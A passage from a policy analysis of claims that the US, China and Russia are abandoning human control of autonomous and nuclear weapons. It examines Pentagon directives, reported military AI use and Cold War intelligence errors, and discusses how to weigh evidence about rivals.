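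If Hoffman's account is right, Perimeter is better evidence of those interests than any summit text. Soviet planners had an unusually strong reason to automate, since they thought a first strike might kill everyone entitled to order a launch. They kept a crew anyway and accepted the risk that its officers would refuse to launch. The main weakness of this evidence is that it comes largely from people who worked on the system or in the forces that ran it, and who may have wanted the system to sound responsible.

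The UN vote and the silence in Shenzhen are weaker evidence. They show that nuclear powers do not want other countries to supervise their command systems, which was already clear from their behaviour in arms control. China's abstention is no more suspicious than the American vote against.

None of this supports the claim that China or Russia is abandoning human control of nuclear weapons. Perimeter is more than forty years old, so its existence is not a new development. If Russia removed its crew or left it switched on in peacetime, that would be evidence of abandonment. In China's case, the clearest sign would be an order allowing missile units to fire on a computer's warning without the leadership's approval.

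In all three countries, the leader is more likely to keep the final decision but have no time to question the warning and options that software supplies. The Lima sentence does not forbid this. American and Chinese officials could start to address it by telling each other whether a person must check every warning against a second, independent source before it reaches the leader.

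## Apply the same tests to the United States

If an analyst treats a feature of the Chinese or Russian armed forces as proof that they have abandoned human control, and the American armed forces share it, the analyst must either draw the same conclusion about the United States or stop treating the feature as proof. The five propositions (permission, capability, fielding, use and wartime abandonment) are also easier to check for the United States, because the Pentagon publishes its main rule and American reporters uncover much of the rest.

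### What the Pentagon's directive permits

The Pentagon first issued its directive on autonomous weapons in 2012 and reissued it on 25 January 2023. The current text, *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Liang (2026) points out in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the phrase has never been clearly defined.

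The directive does not require a person to approve each attack. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* made this point about the earlier version and noted that the phrase "human in the loop" never appeared in Pentagon policy; it doesn't appear in the 2023 version either. According to Breaking Defense, Michael Horowitz, the official who oversaw the update, told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

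The Pentagon relies largely on controls set before a weapon is used. A weapon must complete its attacks within a time and an area that match what its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must break off or get further input from an operator. Engineers have to test how it would perform against an enemy trying to defeat it, lawyers have to review it, and its operators need clear procedures for switching its functions on and off.

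Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and from three before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff are among the three both times. The rule covers a weapon with an autonomous mode even if its crew normally picks every target. But the Pentagon exempts some weapons from this review, including supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles by shooting at equipment such as missiles, not at people. The table applies these rules to some of the weapons discussed earlier.

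| Weapon | Category | Senior review? | Must a person choose each target? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone that flies the last kilometre to a radar an operator has marked | Semi-autonomous | No | Yes |
| Ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles unless the crew stops it | Autonomous, supervised | No | No |
| Drone that hunts for military lorries, with a recall command | Autonomous, supervised | Yes | No |
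| The same drone without a recall command | Autonomous | Yes | No |

The lorry-hunting drone counts as autonomous because the directive treats "a particular formation of enemy tanks" as a target group that an operator can select, but not a whole class of vehicle. Senior officials could still approve it, but the version without a recall command would be harder to approve because the Pentagon's AI principles call for the ability to "disengage or deactivate" a system that misbehaves. That version might meet the requirement by switching itself off.

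A public document therefore confirms *permission* for the United States, subject to conditions, but no public order settles the question for China.

Outsiders know much less about how the Pentagon applies the rule. Before the 2023 update, Horowitz confirmed that no part of the department had yet triggered the full review, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp*. After the update, officials repeatedly declined to say which weapons had gone through the process, as DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported. They may have approved several such weapons or none. The procedure is public, but the Pentagon's silence prevents outsiders from checking whether anyone follows it.

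### The overdue revision

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), he wrote that America's competitors were using AI and autonomous technologies "with little regard for appropriate human oversight or civil liberties". This comes closer to asserting *use* than the earlier American statements, but Trump named no country and cited no evidence.

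The order does not tell the Pentagon to remove any human decision. Trump asked for AI systems that respect the chain of command and for all AI to be "controllable", which the memorandum defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. Either a human in the loop or a human on the loop would meet that definition. The memorandum never mentions "human judgment", the central term of the 2023 directive. The omission may mean nothing, because the detailed rules belong in the directive.

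Observers disagreed about what would follow the order. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) thought it could signal a major change in policy on autonomous warfare. Horowitz, by then out of government, was less worried because he trusted the military to want reliable weapons, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. Republican senator Mike Rounds told NOTUS that the discussion had to include "what the adversaries are doing", so beliefs about China and Russia may well influence the new text.

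The Pentagon did not publish a new version by the deadline. Tan Jingjing, a reporter for China's state news agency, noted this in late September in the Chinese-language article *US and Russia reported to have weakened safety clauses in UN talks on AI weapons* (2026). None seems to have appeared by the start of December. Unless the Pentagon issued one without publishing it, the 2023 text still applies.

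A new version that dropped the requirement for human judgement or senior review would be evidence of abandonment, because the United States would be giving up a public commitment. A change of definition could have a similar effect and attract less attention. If the Pentagon decided that "all lorries of this model" was a target group an operator could select, the lorry-hunting drone would count as semi-autonomous and need no senior review. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), Noah Tan argues for updating the definitions rather than replacing them.

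### A command for autonomous warfare

The Phalanx gun is enough to confirm both *capability* and *fielding*. It is harder to tell whether the United States is fielding weapons that go out and look for targets, and the Pentagon won't say which ones it has reviewed.

On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, to be led by a four-star officer. According to Vincent's *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026), the command is meant to speed up the armed forces' adoption of autonomous and robotic equipment. Hegseth wants to bring the soldiers who use drones together with the engineers who make them so that both can adapt quickly, as Ukraine has done. He also announced new military career paths for people who work with such systems.

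Planning has continued since then. Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) describes a 30 November order that sets deadlines of 7 January 2027 for nominating a commander and 1 October 2027 for the command to begin operating. The Pentagon wants Congress to pass the necessary legislation, but the officials in charge wrote that Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if it doesn't. The Senate Armed Services Committee had already included permission for a robotic and autonomous systems command in its draft defence bill.

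The command's approved mission is to build and sustain cheap "unmanned capabilities", which need not be autonomous, although its name suggests that machines will do the fighting. Vincent reports no change in who must approve an attack. If the PLA set up a command with this name and mission, that would show that China wanted many more drones and perhaps more autonomy, but not that Chinese officers had stopped choosing targets. The same is true of the American command.

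### AI in the war with Iran

The best-known American test of *use* involves software that helps people choose targets. Anthropic's AI model Claude reportedly helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the US operation against Iran in 2026, according to NOTUS. Sputnik cites earlier media reports that the US military used Claude through the Maven Smart System, its AI platform for intelligence and targeting.

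A thousand attacks in a day is one every 86 seconds. A single officer approving them all would have had little time to check each target, but 20 officers sharing the work around the clock would each have had almost half an hour per target. Staff may also have studied many of the targets months before. The total therefore shows that the software helped the military work fast, but not how carefully anyone checked its proposals.

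Early in the war the United States mistakenly struck an Iranian girls' school that its records listed as a military facility, reportedly because the data were out of date. The strike shows a limit of human approval, since an officer who saw only the outdated label would have had no reason to object. To catch the mistake, someone would have had to compare the label with a recent photograph or another source. The strike does not establish that Claude selected the school.

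None of these reports describes a weapon that chose its own target, so they don't confirm *use* as defined earlier. If there was a loss of control, it would have happened at the planning stage.

A Pentagon official told NOTUS that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions", and said the department maintained this position in the directive. The directive contains no such rule, and the Phalanx gun contradicts the official's statement unless firing at a missile is not a critical decision. The statement still matters as a public commitment, because the Pentagon could approve the lorry-hunting drone in compliance with its directive and still break the official's assurance. The word "critical" gives the Americans some room to argue otherwise, as "relevant" does for China in its 2025 white paper.

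There is also some evidence about *wartime abandonment*. In June 2026 Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, relayed a Western report about an internal Pentagon document that revised its targeting doctrine. Humans initiate actions under the existing rules, but the document reportedly foresees a possible move to systems in which AI initiates them under human control. The Sputnik article adds that the speed of war and rivals' progress may require fully autonomous systems. This secondhand account is weak evidence for exact wording, but it also quotes a spokesman for the Joint Chiefs of Staff acknowledging the revision.

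If the report is right, American planners have written down conditions under which they might loosen human control. The 2023 directive already allows the deputy defence secretary to waive the senior review for "urgent military need". Neither document shows that the United States would let weapons attack people without approval in a war. But an American analyst who found similar Chinese documents would probably treat them as a serious warning.

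### The dispute with Anthropic

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth told the Pentagon to require suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance inside the United States. In February and March the Pentagon took what Liang calls "unprecedented coercive actions" against the company.

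Trump's June memorandum turned the Pentagon's position into a general policy. Agencies must make sure that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that American forces depend on. As far as the law permits, they must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, although agency heads can grant exceptions for up to a year.

The government has a reasonable argument. A commander mid-operation can't wait for a software company to decide whether it approves, and voters can't remove the company's executives. Someone who thinks human control means control by accountable commanders could see a supplier's veto as a threat to it. But the Pentagon was also unwilling to leave in place a promise not to use Claude in fully autonomous weapons, so it evidently wanted to keep that option.

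Wanting the option doesn't show that the Pentagon has used it, just as China's five-trait definition doesn't show that China has. The safeguards were also terms of Anthropic's contract, not a rule for the armed forces as a whole. Removing them would leave the directive in force, so the dispute is better evidence of what the Pentagon wants to be free to do than of a human decision it has given up.

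### How this looks from Beijing

The Chinese government used the dispute to present itself as the more responsible side. On 11 March 2026 a journalist asked Jiang Bin, a defence ministry spokesman, about the American demand for unrestricted military use of AI and the use of AI against Venezuela and Iran. Jiang answered that all relevant weapon systems must stay under human control, according to Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026). He warned against "giving algorithms the power to determine life and death" and said that such choices risked a technological runaway.

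If Jiang meant that the United States had already given algorithms this power, he was drawing a large conclusion from American news reports. Like many American statements about China, his answer jumps from a rival's wish for fewer restrictions to a fear of machines that kill on their own. His commitment only repeats the white paper's, and he gave no detail about how the PLA would keep it.

Some Chinese officials may sincerely believe the accusation, or something close to it. Chinese delegates to the UN expert group have said in interviews that they don't consider their definition of autonomous weapons narrow. They thought weapons with no human oversight could soon exist, especially in technologically advanced countries such as the United States. They had an obvious reason to defend their government's proposal, and they were making a forecast. But if they meant it, the five traits partly describe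 what they fear Americans will build, and are not only a way to protect Chinese programmes.

Tan Jingjing's September article gave Chinese readers more grounds for suspicion. It relayed the Washington Post's account of the American and Russian deletions at the UN talks. The two delegations reportedly brought about ten lawyers each, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the changes. Tan added that the Pentagon's directive contains provisions similar to those deleted in Geneva. That is a fair point, and it suggests that a country's diplomacy may not reveal its domestic rules. Tan did not mention China's position in the talks.

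The evidence above does not show that the United States has abandoned human control, because none of it documents an attack that a human was supposed to approve and didn't. But a Chinese official could use it to make a case that would sound at least as strong as the American case against China. That case would include a rule that allows autonomous weapons, a refusal to say which ones the Pentagon has approved, a new command for autonomous warfare and pressure on a company that objected, and nearly every item would be accurate.

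### What American openness is worth

The first advantage the United States has over China and Russia is its published directive, which names the officials responsible, defines its terms and lets outsiders compare American conduct with stated policy. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the dangers but still thought it showed that the Pentagon was serious about having policies and processes. Nothing public from Russia or China sets out a comparable approval process.

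Congress can also turn the Pentagon's policy into law. The Senate committee's draft bill would require human supervision, a way to intervene or stop a weapon, and records of how the weapon selected targets. These requirements would probably prohibit the lorry-hunting drone without a recall command, which the directive does not rule out. The bill would also forbid AI from making the decision to launch nuclear weapons. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, sees both chambers' bills as attempts to limit the Pentagon's power over policy.

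This oversight deserves less credit until it produces results. Liang reported in the summer that the Senate rules might not become law and that the House version gave the Pentagon more discretion. The Senate committee also wanted the department to "maximize uses" of the technology, Liang reported. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, asked Hegseth what he was considering for the new directive and had received no reply when NOTUS published its article.

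The offices that apply the rules are also short of people and money, which can make even a strict approval process ineffective. Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026) summarizes an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office, which found that the Pentagon's AI oversight office is 70 per cent understaffed and nearly half of its plan for responsible AI is unfinished. The administration has also proposed a two-thirds cut to the budget of the office that checks weapons tests.

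The press may be the most important difference. American reporters revealed the deletions in Geneva and the school strike's connection to old data, and Chinese and Russian state media then repeated much of what Western journalists had found. If American drones were regularly attacking people without approval, the story would have a fair chance of leaking. The lack of such reports is some evidence that it isn't happening on a large scale. The lack of similar reports about the PLA is much weaker evidence, because a Chinese journalist who had the story probably couldn't publish it.

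Openness can also make the United States look worse than China. A count of known lapses would be higher for the United States, partly because Americans look for lapses and publish what they find. Openness makes outsiders more likely to learn of an American decision to abandon human control, and it gives officials a reason to hesitate. It doesn't show that American officers examine targets more carefully than Chinese officers do. The United States could also become less open. If the Pentagon classified its revised directive, outsiders would know little more about the current American rule than they do about the Chinese one.

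## Decide whether the claim rests on observation, worst-case planning or mirror imaging

American and Chinese officials accuse each other of letting machines decide whom to kill, although the public evidence doesn't show that either country does so. Many of them probably believe the accusation. The source of that belief matters because a captured order deserves more weight than a general opinion of the enemy, and new evidence is more likely to change the mind of someone who formed the belief from evidence.

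### Five sources of belief

A claim based on *observation* refers to a specific weapon, order or event, and it can go out of date. Suppose a defector from the PLA produced an instruction telling drones to abort whenever they lost contact with their operators. A speaker who relied on observation would have to revise his claim about China. If he didn't, his claim was based on something other than observation.

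*Worst-case planning* describes what a rival could do. A planner may reasonably prepare for Chinese drones that attack without approval before anyone has seen one, provided the audience knows that this is a precaution. The problem starts when someone repeats the briefing's "could" as "will" in a speech. One way to recognize a worst-case claim is to check whether it would be true of any country with the same technology. Both China and Britain, for example, could remove the approval step from a drone with a software update.

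Richards Heuer warned analysts about *mirror imaging*, the assumption that a foreign government wants what one's own would want, in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), a book based on articles he wrote for CIA colleagues. In one of his examples, from 1977, American intelligence found what looked like a nuclear test site in South Africa. Many analysts dismissed it because they could think of no enemy against whom South Africa could use a bomb, but the country went on to build six. Mirror imaging can thus make a rival look safer than it is, as well as more dangerous.

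An analyst can test for mirror imaging by swapping the countries' names. "Faster warfare will force China to take people out of the loop" is just as convincing with "the United States" in place of "China", so it contains no information specific to China. The claim may still be right, since every navy has the same few seconds to respond to an incoming missile. But Chinese leaders who fear losing control of their own forces may not give speed the same weight as an American admiral would.

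A speaker who holds an *enemy image* attributes a rival's conduct to its character. One test for this is to ask what the rival could do that would count in its favour. If the speaker takes a refusal to promise human control as proof of bad intentions, and a promise as proof of lying, nothing the rival does can change the speaker's mind. According to *Jervis War and Misperception*, a summary of the political scientist Robert Jervis's work on such errors, states tend to overestimate one another's hostility and underestimate how threatening they themselves look. When a rival feels threatened and reacts, they treat the reaction as confirmation of its hostility.

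Enemy images and mirror imaging lead to conflicting arguments. The first is that China's values determine whether it removes people from decisions, and the second is that speed forces every military to do so, whatever its values. A speaker who uses both arguments should explain how they fit together.

The usual lists of analysts' errors leave out *advocacy*, making a claim because it helps to win a contract, a budget or looser rules. A listener can ask who gains if people believe the claim, and whether the speaker has ever passed on news about the rival that hurt his own case. Arms makers gain from alarm about China, but campaigners for a treaty also gain if every army seems close to fielding killer robots. A speaker who stands to gain may still be sincere and right, but listeners need to see his evidence.

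### Testing what officials have said

Mark Esper's 2019 remark about Chinese drone sales rests on observation, though of advertising. It was specific enough for others to check, and details like Ziyan's own statement that its swarm attacks after receiving an order should have made later speakers more careful. Esper was also asking for faster investment in AI, so his remark was partly advocacy.

The American AI commission's 2021 report is more mixed. The commissioners' statement that China and Russia had published no equivalent of the Pentagon's directive was an observation, though they should have revised it after Russia's 2022 concept for military AI. Their expectation that "states" would be pressured to rush weapons into service is fairly harmless mirror imaging, because it included the United States. Their prediction that Chinese and Russian promises would be empty reads like an enemy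 image, because they gave no evidence for it.

Lieutenant General Moore's comment about moral compasses is an enemy image and nothing else.

Emil Michael's warning that China would strip the safeguards from stolen American models rests partly on observation, since Chinese military researchers have trained systems on American models' outputs. The rest is a worst case. Anyone who has copied a model could remove its safeguards, but Michael presented that possibility as a forecast by saying "going to". His statement was also advocacy, because he was defending the Pentagon in a dispute with a supplier about such safeguards.

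President Trump's June 2026 memorandum is worded as an observation of what competitors are already doing, but it names none of them. Trump may have had good evidence, since presidents see secret intelligence, but nobody outside the government can check it. The claim also served to justify an order to revise the Pentagon's rules. Until an official provides an example, outsiders should give the claim little weight.

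The claim by Jiang Bin, the Chinese defence ministry's spokesman, is no better. He started from real reports about American military AI, but his warning about algorithms with power over life and death described a worst case, and the contrast with the United States made his own government look good.

### Bombers and missiles that did not exist

A poorly supported claim can still be true, and American intelligence both overestimated and underestimated the Soviet Union. At a Moscow air display in 1955, the Soviet air force seems to have flown the same ten Bison jet bombers past the reviewing stand several times in different formations. American observers thought they had seen at least 20. Allowing for aircraft that would normally be under repair, they concluded that there might be 40, according to the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*. The ten were probably the only Bisons in existence.

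The alarm that followed became known as the "bomber gap". In March 1956 the intelligence agencies forecast that the Soviet Union would have about 400 Bisons and 300 propeller-driven Bears by mid-1959. It built fewer than 100 Bisons and kept about 100 Bears in service.

Part of the error was mirror imaging. The United States had gone from the B-29 to the huge B-36 and then the all-jet B-52, and its analysts expected Soviet designers to follow much the same path. But Soviet leaders never cared as much about heavy bombers, and by the late 1950s they had decided to concentrate on missiles. The analysts also blurred a worst case with a forecast. They wrote in the 1956 estimate that the Soviet Union "could acquire" these forces and was likely to do so, then added that they couldn't be confident it would.

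The "missile gap" followed the Soviet Union's launch of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957. The table compares the main forecasts with what the agencies later found. An ICBM is an intercontinental ballistic missile.

| Date of forecast | Subject | Forecast | Later finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1956 | Heavy bombers in mid-1959 | 700 | 180–205 in 1963, including tankers |
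| December 1957 | ICBMs between mid-1960 and mid-1961 | 500 | 10–25 launchers in September 1961 |
| February 1960 | ICBM launchers in mid-1961 | 140–200 | 10–25 launchers in September 1961 |

Even the figure of 10–25 was somewhat high. By 1963, the agencies had concluded that the Soviet Union deployed only four launchers for its first type of ICBM, according to an estimate the State Department later published as *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack*.

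The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), which Howard Stoertz wrote in 1968, explains how the analysts went wrong. They had good evidence of Soviet missile tests but almost none of missiles in the field. They reasoned correctly that a lack of evidence for deployment didn't prove there was none, but then estimated a large number based on what Soviet industry could build and how valuable ICBMs ought to be to Soviet strategy. Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's estimates, admitted in a draft note of February 1961 that the analysts would have preferred to give no numbers. They felt they had no choice because the threat was so serious.

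The missile analysts found no launchers and assumed there were many, much as the American AI commission found no published Chinese or Russian rules and suggested there might be none. Both groups interpreted missing evidence in the way that made the rival look more dangerous.

The agencies' estimates also followed their interests. *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) records that the Army and Navy had expected 50 Soviet ICBMs on launchers in mid-1961, the CIA 150 and the Air Force 200. The Air Force operated America's bombers and ICBMs, so it had the most to gain from a high estimate. Its intelligence chief still put the number at about 50 after the other agencies had come down to 10–25. He may well have been sincere, but a reader who discounted the Air Force's figure because of its interests would have come closer to the truth. Even the Army and Navy's estimate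 was at least double the true number.

The same analysts were right about shorter-range missiles. They had estimated that the Soviet Union had 250–300 launchers for these, most of them aimed at Europe, and new evidence supported the figure in September 1961, according to the estimate later published as *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*. Two years later, they still struggled to understand why the Soviet Union wanted so many, even though they had had a good explanation for ICBMs that didn't exist.

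### A weapons programme that did exist

In April 1972, the Soviet Union signed the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention, which bans germ weapons. At about the same time, it began expanding its secret germ-weapons programme. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, describes how scientists used the new technique of genetic engineering to try to make diseases more useful in war. The germs they prepared as weapons included those that cause anthrax, plague and smallpox.

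Five military laboratories took part, and nearly 50 institutes and production plants worked under civilian cover, according to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology. The Federation of American Scientists' guide *Biological Weapons* puts peak staff at 25,000 to 32,000.

Western governments had some warning in 1979, when anthrax killed dozens of people in Sverdlovsk, a city with a military biological laboratory. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Outsiders didn't learn the programme's full scale until senior scientists defected, starting in 1989 with Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of the institutes. By his account, the programme was ten times larger than American or British intelligence had estimated, FAS reports. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the Soviet Union had broken the treaty. Russia promised to let British and American visitors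 into its military laboratories but did not keep the promise. Under Vladimir Putin, it again says the work was purely defensive.

The American commissioners could have cited this programme to support their belief that a Russian promise on autonomous weapons would be empty. It is a real precedent for the Russian state, but a much weaker one for China.

The reasons for the Soviet programme complicate the lesson. President Nixon had ended the American offensive germ weapons programme in 1969, and reporters watched the army destroy its stocks. In August 1972 a Soviet delegation visited former weapons laboratories that were becoming cancer research institutes, and its leader complained that the visit was superficial. The KGB told Soviet scientists that the Americans were still developing germ weapons in secret. Zilinskas argues that some officers and officials believed this.

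He suspects mirror imaging as well. In 1970 an American military journal printed an article on weapons that might affect only certain ethnic groups. An article like that in a Soviet military journal would almost always have had official approval, so Soviet officers probably assumed the same of the American one. An American who reads *PLA Daily* can make the reverse mistake of taking an officially authorized article for one person's opinion.

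Leading Soviet biologists who wanted money for genetic engineering also found that the best way to get it was to warn that America would turn the technique into a weapon. Other motives were more aggressive, including the hope of surprising the United States with weapons it couldn't defend against. FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* points out that historians still can't say for certain what the programme was for or which country it targeted.

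### Which case autonomous weapons resemble

Bombers and missiles were large enough for American analysts to count once the launch sites were visible, but a photograph can't show whether a drone's software waits for human approval. Soviet biological weapons were similarly hard to detect, because scientists grew the germs in institutes that also did civilian work. Autonomous weapons may be even easier to hide, since the Soviet programme needed tens of thousands of people, while a small team of programmers could write a setting that removes the approval step. Analysts who have found no such setting in Chinese drones have therefore learned very little.

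The secret is harder to keep once an army starts to use the setting. Crews have to train with it, and some drones will fail and leave their code in the wreckage, as one did in Zaporizhzhia. The biological programme stayed largely hidden for nearly two decades partly because no war exposed it. For the same reason, China is harder to assess in peacetime, while Ukrainian engineers get new evidence about Russia whenever they recover one of its drones.

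Much of the material that alarms Americans about China looks like the evidence behind the bomber gap. It comes from parades, televised demonstrations and brochures, whose producers want the weapons to look impressive. The Soviet Union wanted the same in the 1950s, when it encouraged foreigners to believe it had many more ICBMs than it did. Someone who sees one soldier controlling 200 drones on Chinese television and concludes that whole brigades can do the same is repeating the mistake of the Americans who inferred a large Soviet bomber fleet from a 1955 air show.

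The missile gap is therefore the better guide for estimating how many capable weapons China has, and the Soviet biological programme is the better guide for judging what China's secret orders and settings permit. The biological case is misleading in one respect, because Soviet leaders had to hide a programme that broke a ban they had signed. No treaty bans autonomous weapons, so Russia's deputy defence minister could speak publicly about AI modules that find and strike targets by themselves. China has somewhat more reason for secrecy, since its 2025 white paper calls for human control of all relevant weapons.

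Three episodes can't show how often governments overestimate or underestimate their rivals. People remember these ones because the errors were so large.

### What hearing about rivals does to public opinion

Claims about a rival's weapons can affect policy whether or not they are true. In 2013 the political scientist Charli Carpenter surveyed Americans about fully autonomous weapons. She wrote in *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016) that a majority opposed them, including most of the military personnel who answered.

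Michael Horowitz, who later oversaw the Pentagon's 2023 directive, used Carpenter's survey as the starting point for *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (2016). In two experiments, he varied what American respondents learned about the situation before they gave their view. Most of those given no context opposed autonomous weapons, but support for developing them rose significantly among those who heard that other countries or armed groups were doing so. *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*, in The Colgate Maroon-News, reported that Horowitz later told students that people's moral qualms "go away" once they hear that adversaries already have the technology.

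Carpenter objected to using his study to measure the public's conscience. Campaigners argue that the law of war forbids weapons that offend the public conscience, and the answers people give after hearing about a threat may not be the right measure of it. But the objection does not weaken the finding that matters here, that information about rivals changed people's answers.

More recent work mostly supports Horowitz. *AI on the Battlefield?* describes a survey of 2,500 Americans in which support for lethal autonomous weapons rose after people learned that other countries were already developing them, whether those countries were rivals or allies. Fear can't easily explain the effect of allies, because Americans have little reason to fear their allies' weapons. Some respondents may have found the weapons more acceptable once other countries were building them, or wanted the United States to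 keep up.

*Adopting AI* (2023) found that average support for autonomous weapons in American surveys from 2018 and 2020 rose from 2.03 to 2.31 on the survey's scale when the question described a situation of high importance to national security. This increase of about 14 per cent is real, but too small to suggest that moral objections collapsed.

Studies outside the United States give less consistent results. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* summarizes an experiment that Ondřej Rosendorf and three colleagues ran in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Whether people were told that the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference to their support for the weapons. Information about the risk of hitting the wrong target had similar effects in all four countries. Chinese respondents were more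 supportive overall, which may reflect Chinese public opinion but doesn't show what Chinese generals permit.

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a January 2026 survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, including China and the United States. It covered six military uses of AI, from analysing satellite images to a system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention. The fully autonomous system was the least popular use in every country, which counts against the idea that the Chinese public has no objection to machines that kill. People who took a harder line on military force were more favourable to military AI in general, and so were Europeans who distrusted Russia. The survey was not an experiment, so it can't show that distrust caused the support.

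Not everyone changes their mind under threat, either. In *Morally opposed?*, Horowitz and Maxey (2026) found that moral conviction about autonomous weapons was common, though some people's views depended on results, especially whether the weapons would protect civilians.

Most of these experiments measured an answer given minutes after a single prompt, and members of the public do not write targeting rules. But the results suggest that an official who wants looser limits has something to gain from saying that rivals have none. Listeners will probably react the same way whether the claim is based on a captured order or a sales brochure.

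### The case for planning for the worst, and the danger in it

Military planners can't wait for certainty. If China changed a setting on the first day of a war to let its drones attack without human approval, American commanders might learn of it only when the drones arrived. Even a small chance of such an attack can justify a large expense. Suppose that jammers and anti-drone guns for a base would cost $1 billion and would prevent losses of $50 billion if an autonomous swarm attacked it. Buying them makes sense if the chance of an attack is above 2 per cent.

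Domsalla's *Perception and Misperception in International Politics Precis* summarizes another argument, based on deterrence, from Jervis's best-known book. An aggressor who thinks his opponents are weak or irresolute may be tempted to attack, so states that want peace must avoid looking weak. Britain and France trusted Hitler too much in the 1930s. On this view, underestimating China is a worse mistake than overestimating it, because it could lead to losing a war rather than wasting money.

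These arguments support taking precautions, but they don't prove that the threat exists. An official who thinks there is a 2 per cent chance of an autonomous attack can honestly ask for the jammers, but he can't honestly tell Congress that China has given up human control. The arguments also support some precautions much better than others. Jammers and defensive guns protect a base whether or not a Chinese officer approved the attack, but letting American attack drones choose their own targets would not stop the incoming swarm. There may be good reasons to let them, such as enemy jamming, but these would apply even if China kept a person in charge of every strike.

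The main objection to worst-case planning is that it can cause the outcome it is meant to guard against. Suppose the Pentagon removes an approval step because it expects the PLA to do the same. Chinese officers read about the change, conclude that the Americans have gone first, and remove their own approval step. American officials then say they were right. Scholars call this a spiral, and Jervis's book discusses the First World War as an example, according to The Cove's *Book Review Perception and Misperception in International Politics*.

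Parts of this loop are already visible. Chinese military writers have cited the American AI commission, which warned Americans about China, as evidence that the United States means to dominate military AI. The loop went further in the Soviet biological weapons programme, whose leaders cheated in secret partly because they falsely believed the Americans were cheating. Their cheating then gave Western governments reason to fear them.

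But armies can also give up control without a spiral, and Jervis was wary of treating the spiral as a general law. In *Hypotheses on Misperception*, he remarked that scholars who favoured the idea stated it in "general, if not universal" terms. Jamming seems to be the main reason Russia and Ukraine tested drones that pick their own targets, and they would probably have done so whatever each believed about the other's rules. Restraint doesn't reliably stop a rival either. The United States gave up its biological weapons openly and let Soviet officials visit the laboratories, but the Soviet Union expanded its own programme.

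The Soviet biological weapons programme is the strongest case for suspicion, but it is a poor argument for copying a rival. The Soviet Union built the largest such programme in the world while the United States kept no offensive one. The worst American fears about Soviet cheating would have been largely correct, yet the United States didn't need germ weapons of its own because it had nuclear weapons to deter an attack.

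How long the United States can safely wait for evidence depends on how fast it could respond. In the 1950s a country that discovered a missile gap would have needed years to close it, but the United States could change a software setting on its drones as quickly as China could. It could develop and test an autonomous mode, train crews to use it and keep it switched off until there was evidence that it was needed. That would make waiting less risky, although the first days of a war might still go badly.

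A weakness of this option is that China would see an American weapon with an autonomous mode and could draw the same conclusion about it that Americans draw about Chinese ones. The Pentagon could reduce that risk by publishing who may switch the mode on and under what conditions. It could also put an expiry date on any wartime permission and require new evidence about the enemy before renewing it.

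## Combine the evidence and put numbers on the judgement

An official who needs new evidence about the enemy before renewing a wartime permission also needs a way to weigh it. Sales brochures, newspaper articles and wrecked drones give conflicting evidence. Two officials can examine all of it, reach opposite conclusions and never find out which item they disagree about. If they each put a number on every item, they can compare the numbers to see where they disagree.

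### How much one piece of evidence should count

The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Suppose 100 armies let some of their weapons attack without human approval, and 60 of them would eventually lose a drone that investigators judged to have chosen its own targets. Among 100 armies that always require approval, ten might also lose a drone that investigators judged this way, because they misread the software or didn't know that an operator had chosen the target before launch. The likelihood ratio is then 60 divided by 10, or 6.

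A ratio below 1 counts against the claim. If the ratio is exactly 1, the evidence should change nobody's mind, however alarming it sounds.

Bayes' theorem is the rule for combining these ratios. In *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, an account of tests he took part in as a CIA analyst, Zlotnick writes it as R = P × L, where P is the odds that the claim is true before the evidence arrives, L is the likelihood ratio and R is the odds afterwards. Odds are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 20 per cent gives odds of 20/80, or 0.25. In Zlotnick's example, if foreign troops are twice as likely to move to a border when war is imminent as when it isn't, seeing them move doubles the odds that war is imminent.

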